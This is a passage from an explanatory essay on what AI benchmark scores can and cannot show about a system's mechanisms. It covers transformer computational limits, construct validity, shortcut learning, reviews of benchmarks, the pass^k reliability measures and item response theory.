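| The universe, on Lloyd's estimate | 10⁹⁰ | 299 bits | 60 words |
| The universe, on the surface-area limit | 10¹²⁰ | 399 bits | 80 words |
| The universe, on Shieber's first estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 665 bits | 133 words |

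Testing whether a real model uses a lookup table doesn't require knowing the size of the universe, because the model's own storage is limited. With strings of 300 bits, a trillion-parameter model that used all its storage for the table would have almost none of the answers and would have to guess. It would get twenty random strings right about once in a million attempts, so a model that gets all twenty right is almost certainly not using the table.

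The system could still be using one of many other methods. It might count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. It might cut the string into 15 blocks of 20 bits, look up each block in a table with a million entries and combine the results. A system with a code interpreter could write a one-line program. If the tester had made each string by writing a shorter one twice, the answer would always be "even", and the system could score 100% without reading the string.

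### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A tester who knows the architecture can bound time as well as size. A transformer divides its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a fixed stack of layers. In one *pass* through the stack, each layer updates every position at once, using information from other positions, and the last layer yields the next token. A longer input gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. The switch-flipping method takes one step per bit, so a transformer can't carry it out in a single pass once the string has many more bits than the transformer has layers.

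In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the number of layers is fixed and the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a *threshold circuit* of constant depth and polynomial size can compute anything the transformer can. Its gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and "constant depth" means that the number of layers of gates doesn't grow with the input length.

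Parity is within this limit. One layer of gates can test whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A final gate then adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on. A string with three 1s gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the parity is odd, and a string with four gives 0, which means it is even. A correct answer in one pass is therefore no evidence that a network carries a state forward from bit to bit, just as the feed-forward equivalent of a recurrent network matches its outputs without feedback.

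Other problems appear to be harder, such as finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of *n* shuffles. The cups can be in only 120 orders, so a machine that follows the shuffles one at a time needs just seven bits to store the current order. Complexity theorists believe that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can't solve this problem for every *n*, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions can solve it in one pass at every length either. In 2024, Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty extended the limit to several common *state-space models*, an alternative to transformers that people often describe as recurrent. An architecture's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it can keep track of a changing situation.

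These results describe what happens as the input grows without limit. They don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. A network can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds can combine 1,024 shuffles, and each further round doubles that number. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A model with many layers might therefore handle quite long lists in one pass without contradicting the earlier theorem.

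### Why written steps extend the limit

When a model writes out its work, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, then apply the second shuffle to that order. Each pass performs one easy step, and the text holds the state between passes.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that how much this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, including the one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slight change to how standard transformers rescale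 their internal numbers.

To draw conclusions about architecture, a tester has to know how many passes the model made before it answered. The same model may track a thousand shuffles when it can write out intermediate steps but fail at fifty when it must answer immediately, which would suggest that it kept track of the state in the text it wrote. But some companies hide the intermediate text from users, so an answer that looks immediate may have taken thousands of passes.

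### Scores at one length and at many

A score at a single length is compatible with very different mechanisms. Suppose one system has a complete parity table for strings of up to 20 bits and guesses at anything longer. Another flips a switch at every 1, but at each bit there is a probability ε that it ends up in the wrong position. Two such errors cancel out, so the second system's accuracy on strings of length *n* is

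*A*(*n*) = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the two systems would score as follows. The third row shows the second system when it is limited to 400 written steps and must then guess.

| System | 20 bits | 100 bits | 300 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table up to 20 bits | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Step by step, 0.1% error per bit | 98% | 91% | 77% | 57% |
| Step by step, stopped after 400 steps | 98% | 91% | 77% | 50% |

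At 20 bits the table looks slightly better than the method that would work at any length. At 100 bits the step-by-step system scores 91%, but so would a system that had memorised 82% of the strings and guessed the rest. Testing both at a longer length can distinguish them. If ε is estimated from the step-by-step system's score at 100 bits, its score at 300 should be about 77%. Partial memorisation gives no reason to expect that number, and a store that covered 82% of the 100-bit strings would cover practically none of the 300-bit ones.

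The evidence still supports an explanation only relative to the alternatives considered. A system that switches between two methods could also show a smooth decline in performance, and longer problems may differ from shorter ones in more than length. In the cups test, for instance, the number of cups and the kinds of shuffle should stay constant as the list of shuffles grows.

Failure on long problems is especially easy to mistake for a limit of the architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems describe what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. Some transformer can compute parity in one pass, for example, but transformers trained on short strings often fail on longer ones. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in 2024 that this is because changing any one bit reverses the answer. The parameter settings that make a network sensitive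 to every part of a long input are isolated, so training has trouble reaching them. If further training on longer strings fixes the failure without changing the architecture, the architecture was not the cause.

The limit on output can by itself cause a sudden collapse in performance. Critics offered this explanation for some puzzle experiments in 2025. If a model needs ten tokens to write down the order of the cups after each shuffle and may write only 10,000, it runs out of room after 1,000 shuffles even if it has made no mistakes. A tester can check for this by doubling the limit or asking for a shorter notation. If doubling the limit moves the collapse to about 2,000 shuffles, the model was running out of room. If the collapse doesn't move, the tester has to look for another cause, such as training or small errors that add up.

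## How the critique of benchmark scores developed

Moore's theorem applies to every test of outputs, however carefully designed. Critics of benchmarks also make the more practical complaint that people who build and cite tests often haven't established what the tests measure. Psychologists argued about this decades before anyone tested a language model.

### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Its main innovation was the term *construct validity*, which Cronbach and Meehl set out to explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Meehl had sat on the subcommittee that first formulated the idea.

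The committee distinguished four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl group two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, as *criterion-oriented*. To check for this kind of validity, the investigator gives people the test, measures an outcome of interest independently and computes the correlation. An airline could check a test for pilots this way, by seeing whether high scorers later pass flight training. *Content validity* requires the questions to be a fair sample of a known subject, such as the words on a spelling syllabus.

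Construct validity applies to tests of qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, for which no single outcome or syllabus is an accepted standard. Cronbach and Meehl proposed using a *nomological network* to assess it. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the term as "lawful network". The researcher states a theory that links the quality to other qualities and to things people can observe, then tests the theory's predictions. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery and have little to do with vocabulary. If they don't rise, the test may measure something other than anxiety, or the theory may be wrong about surgery. One failed prediction can't show which, so establishing construct validity takes many studies.

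Psychologists still use the term "construct validity", but Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify it with the nomological networks Cronbach and Meehl proposed, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Critics who hold AI benchmarks to Cronbach and Meehl's standard are asking for a kind of validation that psychologists seldom carry out.

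### Newell on isolated experiments

In 1972 Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and artificial intelligence, commented on the papers at a symposium. In his remarks, published in 1973 as *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he praised the experiments but said they left him "half distressed and half confused". Psychologists would discover a phenomenon, run follow-up studies and then explain it by choosing between two opposites, such as searching memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell listed about sixty phenomena and two dozen such oppositions. He doubted that decades more of the same would produce a theory of the mind, because nobody was working out how the answers fitted together.

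He also warned against averaging over different methods of doing a task. If each person in an experiment learns a word suddenly, but on a different trial, the average score rises smoothly. A researcher who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that people learned the word gradually. An aggregate benchmark score can mislead in the same way if a system solves some tasks by calculation and others from memory.

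One of Newell's remedies was to build a single program that performs many tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he pursued this with a system called SOAR until his death in 1992. SOAR was a theory of cognition whose parts its builders had chosen and could explain. A modern language model also performs many tasks, but it doesn't do what Newell wanted, because training a network on text produces the performance without such a theory.

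### Skill, ability and the price of data

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo brought psychological testing into the evaluation of AI. In a 2017 paper he described most of the field's testing as task-oriented, meaning that researchers pick a task, build a system for it and measure how well the system does. This works for someone who wants a chess program. It is much less informative about a system meant to be general, because specialised methods can improve the score on each task without making the system any better at the next one. He proposed testing abilities instead, using tasks chosen for their demands and difficulty, to produce a profile that helps predict performance on tasks outside the test. The proposal leaves open which abilities a machine has, since skills that go together in people may not go together in software.

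François Chollet, then at Google, asked in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) how a system had acquired its skill. He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

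Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

credit = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system's makers built in, *experience* is what it has learned from, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond both. If two systems reach the same skill but one needed ten times the priors and experience, that one gets at most a tenth of the credit, and even less if the extra experience made the test more familiar.

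The formula is hard to apply. Chollet measured its terms by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no general method can find. Companies also rarely publish their training data. His practical substitute was a benchmark called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and need only ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting, which limits how much skill a developer can build in beforehand.

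### Shortcuts and tests of everything

In their 2020 paper *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues explained how a network can get high scores without the intended ability. The paper begins with an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling similar colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

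Networks take a similar shortcut when they recognise cows by the grass around them. Developers usually split one collection of pictures into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works in training also works on the test. Geirhos and colleagues recommended tests that separate the shortcut from the intended feature, such as a picture of a cow on a beach. This goes beyond the point that a score can be ambiguous, because testers can use it to decide which new items to write.

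In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to the claims people made for the best-known benchmarks. Researchers treated success on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as progress in vision generally, and success on GLUE, a set of language tasks, as progress in understanding language. Raji and colleagues compared these benchmarks to the museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that any collection is finite and reflects its makers' choices, so a larger one would not be general either. They wanted narrower tests, with claims that were narrower too.

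Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, also in 2021, thought researchers could repair language benchmarks. They wanted a good score to imply good performance on the same task elsewhere, and they asked for accurate answer keys, enough questions to detect real differences between models, and ways of exposing harmful social biases. But they criticised the popular remedy of collecting questions that current models get wrong, because it guarantees low scores and may obscure the ability the test is supposed to measure. Their warning qualifies the advice of Geirhos and colleagues. A picture of a cow on a beach is a good test item because it separates two explanations, and it would remain one even if every network got it right.

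### A review of 445 benchmarks

These authors argued mostly from examples. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common the problems were. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 of them and answered a standard list of questions about each.

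Reasoning was a common target, tested by 18.5% of the benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% chose some of their items because they were easy to get, which can bias a test in ways its builders don't notice. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam called AIME. Because the exam doesn't allow calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a score on them doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

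Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep out other demands, such as a difficult answer format.
3. Sample the tasks so that they represent the whole area.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether the test items have leaked into training data.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is named after.

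They apply these to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably inflated later scores, since models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems. They are less convinced that solving the problems shows logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

The review's measurements are rough. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't discuss validity, so the 53% describes what authors report rather than how many benchmarks are valid.

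The GSM8K case also suggests that a benchmark can stop being valid. Schmon's *Measuring the Ruler* argues that researchers have to validate a benchmark together with the system that takes it, because systems with different training histories can reach the same score in different ways. On this view, when most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its users should ask both whether they need a harder one and whether it still measures the same thing.

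### Putting the theory on a card

In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem starts before measurement, because nobody can say how much of an ability a test covers until someone has said what the ability consists of. Psychologists divide "theory of mind", for example, into understanding what other people believe and understanding what they feel. In most theory-of-mind tests for language models, the model reads a short story in which a character believes something false, then has to say what the character thinks. A high score on these tests supports a claim only about understanding beliefs.

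They propose that a short document, the Theory Trace Card, accompany a benchmark. It records the theory the benchmark adopts, the parts into which that theory divides the ability, which of those parts the benchmark tests, the task and its scoring rule, and the conclusions a score can support. In one worked example, a model taking an empathy benchmark reads about someone's situation and chooses an emotion from a list. The theory divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, keeping self and other apart, taking the other's perspective, and regulating one's own emotions. The card shows that the benchmark tests only perspective-taking.

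A card takes little effort to fill in and can describe benchmarks that already exist. But it records a theory without testing it, as Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge. Two people may also fill in the same card differently. The researchers consider this useful, because a disagreement about what empathy is would otherwise stay hidden in the choice of questions.

### Kalaitzidis's audit

Other critics want evidence about what goes on inside the system. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) compares AI evaluation to behaviourism, the school that restricted psychologists to studying observable behaviour for about half a century. He thinks better tests of the same kind can't solve the problem, because words such as "reasons" and "understands" describe a process, and a score measures only its result.

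Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, turns this into a procedure. He argues that benchmarks change the abilities they are supposed to measure. Once researchers accept a score as evidence of an ability, they build systems that raise the score, and after a while "the ability" means whatever those systems do. His audit has four steps:

1. State the ability that someone claims for the system.
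2. Identify the theory behind the claim.
3. Work out what the theory requires of the system's architecture and its environment.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the required mechanism from one that gets by without it.

Kalaitzidis tries it on a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own. One part of their design would learn by watching, another by acting, and a third would switch between them. They suggest testing such a machine by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as a child does. Kalaitzidis points out that the proposal invokes Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, in which a system learns by correcting its errors in real time as its surroundings respond. Counting attempts can't show whether the machine has that feedback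 loop. He calls this failure *architectural indistinguishability*, meaning that some architectures that cannot contain the mechanism can still pass the test. He would cut the feedback while the machine is learning and see whether its learning suffers.

The audit is easier to judge on a smaller claim. Suppose a company says its shopping agent "keeps track of its spending". The evidence is a benchmark of 200 errands, each with a shopping list and a $100 limit. The agent bought everything on the list within the limit on 98% of the errands.

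The first step is to state the precise claim, which is that in the model and harness together, what the agent has already spent affects what it buys next. The underlying theory is that this requires a record that changes with each purchase and a purchasing decision that depends on that record. The fourth step shows that if the cheapest version of every list costs less than $100, an agent with no record can pass by always buying the cheapest item.

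A better benchmark would use pairs of errands in which the agent sees the same optional $20 item at the last step. In one errand it has $30 left and should buy the item, and in the other it has $10 left and should not. An agent whose choice doesn't depend on its earlier purchases buys the item with the same probability *p* both times. It is right with probability *p* in the first errand and 1 − *p* in the second, so it averages 50% whatever *p* is. If an agent gets 95% of these decisions right over many pairs, the tester can reject the explanation that it ignores its past spending.

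The paired test still can't show where the record is kept. The model might add up the prices in its text, the harness might keep a ledger, or the agent might read the total from the shop's basket page. Hiding the basket total would test the last possibility. If performance then falls to 50%, the agent was relying on that total.

This example shows that the fourth step is useful but that Kalaitzidis states it too strongly. He says a test fails if it cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism. Moore proved that no finite test of outputs can do that against every possible rival, so an auditor has to name the rivals that matter. Kalaitzidis's example of an impossible mechanism also depends on whether he means the model or the system. He says a system with fixed weights and no recurrence can't have real-time feedback. But a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message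 and edits the program does get feedback from its surroundings through its harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. He could reply that the agent will make the same mistake in its next job, but that is a different claim and needs a different test.

### Process audits

Richardson and colleagues also want to compare processes, with a method that works on people as well as machines. They list seven features of intelligent work: trying and revising, returning to a problem over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worth solving, answering to other people, and changing as a result of practice. They call two systems "strongly equivalent" to the extent that they share these features. They distinguish this sense of the term from Pylyshyn's stricter "hard equivalence". In their sense, two systems could share all seven features and still use entirely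 different algorithms.

They propose measuring the features with *process audits*, in which assessors score everything a person or system does during a task as well as the answer, so a solver could give a worse answer than its rival and still do better on the audit. In one probe, the problem sounds as though it has a single answer but lacks the information needed to reach one, and the assessors check whether the solver notices. In another, the solver receives new information halfway through. In a third, someone disputes the solver's answer, and the assessors judge whether the solver engages with the objection or simply gives in. In the last, the solver gets a related problem in a later session, after the tester has removed its stored record of the first.

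The probes can reveal differences that don't show up in a final score. In a separate study that Richardson and colleagues cite, Rmus and colleagues gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and AI agents, and could tell the two groups apart by process measures even on tasks where both performed equally well. But Richardson and colleagues have not yet run their own audit. Its results wouldn't identify an algorithm, because they would also come from behaviour, though in finer detail than a benchmark records. The last probe also holds machines to a stricter standard than it appears to, since a scientist who lost her notebooks would do worse too, and few people would conclude that she had not been working on the problem over time.

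### Ranking methods and attributing capabilities

Dipam Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, also from 2026, separates two claims that people base on the same number. When a leaderboard reports "95% on Benchmark X", the reader may conclude that one method is better than another or that the winner has a certain capability. According to Paul, a ranking needs only reliability, which means that the order stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. A claim about capability needs validity, which he takes to require success beyond the kind of question in the benchmark.

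He therefore predicts that the ranking should survive if a tester rewrites the questions but keeps their structure, and that scores should collapse if the tester changes the structure. On the first prediction, he reports that rankings within each group of models on 264,761 paraphrased questions agreed with the original rankings at τ > 0.9. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models and is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all reverse. With ten models there are 45 pairs, so a τ above 0.9 means that at most two pairs changed order.

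Other studies of paraphrasing disagree about whether it changes how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks for 34 models and found that rankings stayed fairly stable while absolute scores changed, much as Paul would expect. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that rewording questions without changing their meaning altered rankings significantly, especially when the vocabulary changed. *RankShift* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering multiple-choice answers changed a leaderboard. The studies may disagree partly because they compared different models. Two models that score 90.1% and 90.3% can swap places if a few answers change, but models that score 50% and 90% almost never will.

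For the second half, Paul cites two benchmarks with newer versions. On SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can fix faults in real software, the score fell from 93.9% on the "Verified" version to 77.8% on the "Pro" version, and the rankings stayed the same. On the successors to Chollet's puzzles, the score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release, however, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's standard harness.

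A fall of 16 points is hardly a collapse, and the larger fall has more than one possible cause. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles with worked examples, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A system that does well on the first and badly on the second may have solved the puzzles by a shortcut, or it may reason well about puzzles but explore badly. Researchers testing the prediction also have to specify which changes alter the structure before anyone sees the scores, because the prediction can't fail if a change counts as structural only when scores fall.

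### When prediction is enough

Many users will never ask what a benchmark measures in the psychologists' sense. A firm that buys the shopping agent wants to know how often it will overspend, and may not care whether it keeps a ledger. Cronbach and Meehl's criterion-oriented validation is meant for this case. The firm can run the agent on 500 of last year's orders, count the failures and decide, without any theory of spending. High scores may also be evidence of consistency. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that models that perform very well on a task also tend to behave more consistently on it than their high success rate alone would produce. But Paul found two models with perfect scores, one about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrase as the other, so the firm should still vary the wording of its orders.

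Kalaitzidis says that his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method. Nobody has yet run that comparison, so the idea that every buyer should demand evidence of mechanism is still a hypothesis. The demand is already justified when a company says its agent "keeps track", because that is a claim about mechanism.

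The hypothesis is plausible where conditions change. An agent that always buys the cheapest item will do well on last year's orders but overspend as soon as prices rise, and a buyer who knows how the agent works can predict this. Knowing the mechanism also matters when the outcomes can't be collected safely, for instance if a single failure would be ruinous.

Anyone who argues that a benchmark doesn't need construct validity as long as it predicts useful behaviour still has to show that it does, by comparing scores with an independent measure of that behaviour. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a third of benchmark papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

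Defenders also point to critics' past claims about what models could not do. In January 2022, LeCun said in an interview with Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models answered his example correctly. Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC did not appear approachable by any existing machine-learning technique. He was describing the methods of the time, but others read ARC as a barrier for language models in general. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it, or 87.5% with far more computation. Models also seem to be making progress on ARC-AGI-3.

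These reversals are evidence against concluding from a failed test that systems of a certain kind lack an ability. Critics who do this are inferring how a system works from its score, as are enthusiasts who conclude from a pass that it reasons. A low score can come from a bad harness, too little training or a limit on output, and any of these can change within months. But the reversals don't show that the high scores mean what people think they mean. On Chollet's definition, o3's result would count as intelligence only to the extent that the system reached it efficiently. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC's public training puzzles, and o3's best score took about 172 times as much computation as its lower one.

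## What patterns across tasks and repeated runs show

A tester who keeps the result of every attempt at every task can find out which puzzles a system solved and whether it would solve the same ones again, which a score such as o3's 75.7% does not show.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks that require a system to remember very little and 50 that require it to remember a lot. Systems A and B both score 60 out of 100. A passes 48 low-memory tasks and 12 high-memory ones, while B passes 30 of each. A customer then gives both systems a new test with 10 low-memory tasks and 90 high-memory ones. At its earlier rates of 96% and 24%, A should pass about 31:

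0.96 × 10 + 0.24 × 90 = 31.2

B should still pass 60, almost twice as many.

This forecast assumes only that the new tasks in each group resemble the old ones. It doesn't show that memory limits A's performance. If the high-memory tasks also have longer instructions, A may have trouble with the instructions instead.

### Success on every attempt

Results also vary from one run to the next, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called *pass^k*, together with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It is the probability that a system succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success in one attempt at task *i*, there are *N* tasks, and attempts are independent, then

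pass^k = (*p₁*ᵏ + *p₂*ᵏ + … + *p_N*ᵏ) / *N*

Two systems that both score 90% on single attempts can have very different pass^8 scores. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each task and its failures are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. A firm that knows which tasks always fail can give them to a person, but it can't do that if any task might fail.

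To estimate pass^k for a task, *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, uses

C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where *s* is the number of successes in *n* runs and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The result is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight is free of failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The estimator is correct on average over many tasks, but for a single task it is very erratic. One more success in the ten runs would have raised it from 2.2% to 20%, and two more to 100%.

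A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a gap between pass@k and the single-attempt score shows that a system can produce some solutions, but not consistently.

The gap between passing a task once and passing it every time can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The agent using Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20, the chance of passing a task on all 20 attempts, was only 17.6%. The agent using GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind the one using Claude Opus 5, at 47.5%. If Astra's agent had had the same 58.3% chance of passing each task, its pass^20 would have been about 1 in 50,000, so most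 of its successes must have come from tasks it passed nearly every time.

These pass^20 figures are somewhat high. The researchers estimated them by raising the success rate on each task to the twentieth power, so a task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a success. For GPT-5.2 this gives 11.8%, although its agent passed only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 runs.

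*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. An agent that sometimes solves a task has what it needs but is inconsistent. If it never solves the task, the task may be beyond it, its harness may lack a tool, or the answer key may be wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and their failures recurred on repeated attempts. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it passed each task either every time or never.

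An agent can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of costs and *trajectories* (the actions an agent takes and their order). Of two agents with the same pass^k, one could repeat a fixed procedure while the other improvises each time.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

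Counting successes by group doesn't help a tester predict the result of a task that belongs to none of the groups. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, instead gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of success is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718…. The *discrimination*, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability rises past difficulty. With *a* = 1, a system has an 88% chance if its ability is two points above the task's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 12% if its ability is two points below. For a multiple-choice question with a chance *g* of guessing correctly, the formula becomes *g* + (1 − *g*)P.

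Statisticians cannot observe *θ* or *b* directly, so they estimate them together by finding the values that best fit a table of many systems' results on many tasks. Adding systems or tasks to the table can therefore change the estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this kind of scale for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model and gives each benchmark its own logistic curve.

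A single ability value, *θ*, can't describe both system A and system B. If a higher *θ* always improves the chance of success, the system with the higher *θ* must have the better chance on every task. But A does better on the low-memory tasks and B on the high-memory ones, so a model that fits both systems needs at least two abilities.

### Triangulating several abilities

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) tried to infer several of a system's abilities from its own results, without comparing it to other systems. They consider an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may lack what psychologists call *object permanence*, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. It may also have forgotten where the reward was, or be unable to get there. If the agent does well on other tasks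 that test memory and navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

To turn this reasoning into a calculation, the researchers first write down how each feature of a task makes demands on each ability. They then use Bayes' theorem to find the ability levels that best explain the agent's successes and failures. In a simple search task, for example, they multiply the agent's chance of seeing the reward by its chance of navigating to it, because navigation skill doesn't help an agent that can't see where to go.

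The researchers first applied the method to 68 entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which programs search a simulated arena for rewards. For entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the inferred abilities predicted results on held-out tasks better than the average score did. But nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so they couldn't check whether the inferred ones were right.

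For a stricter test, the researchers split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on object-permanence tasks. Team B saw only the results and tried to infer each agent's abilities. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was especially good at identifying which other skill was missing in agents that had object permanence.

Team B failed to spot the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with rules such as going where they last saw the reward. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because its model didn't include the type of task. Triangulation can therefore find the best explanation only among those the tester's model can express. To expose a fraudster that follows the last-seen rule, the tester would need tasks in which that rule fails, such as one where the reward keeps rolling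 after it disappears behind a wall.

### ADeLe's demand profiles

A model like Team B's takes expert work for every new test. Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the triangulation study, also helped develop a more general method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how much work a question involves and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

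GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve a question at each further level, but the researchers haven't calibrated this on real people. On a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o agreed well with five of the researchers, who had settled their own disagreements first.

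Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions. On each scale, they define a model's ability as the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 4 fails about half of such questions at level 4.

Their main example is a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Two benchmarks that are both supposed to test mathematical reasoning gave it very different scores. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, whose typical questions demand levels 2 and 1 of these abilities, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems demand around level 4 and sometimes 5. Together, the results show how far the model's ability extends, though someone could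 cite GSM8K alone to argue that it reasons or OlymMATH alone to argue that it doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check construct validity, which they say requires a benchmark to have a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to test and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA are meant to test reasoning about when events happened, but their questions varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. Three other benchmarks about time, Date Arithmetic, MCTACO and TimeDial, made such low demands of every kind that GPT-4o scored at least 95% on each.

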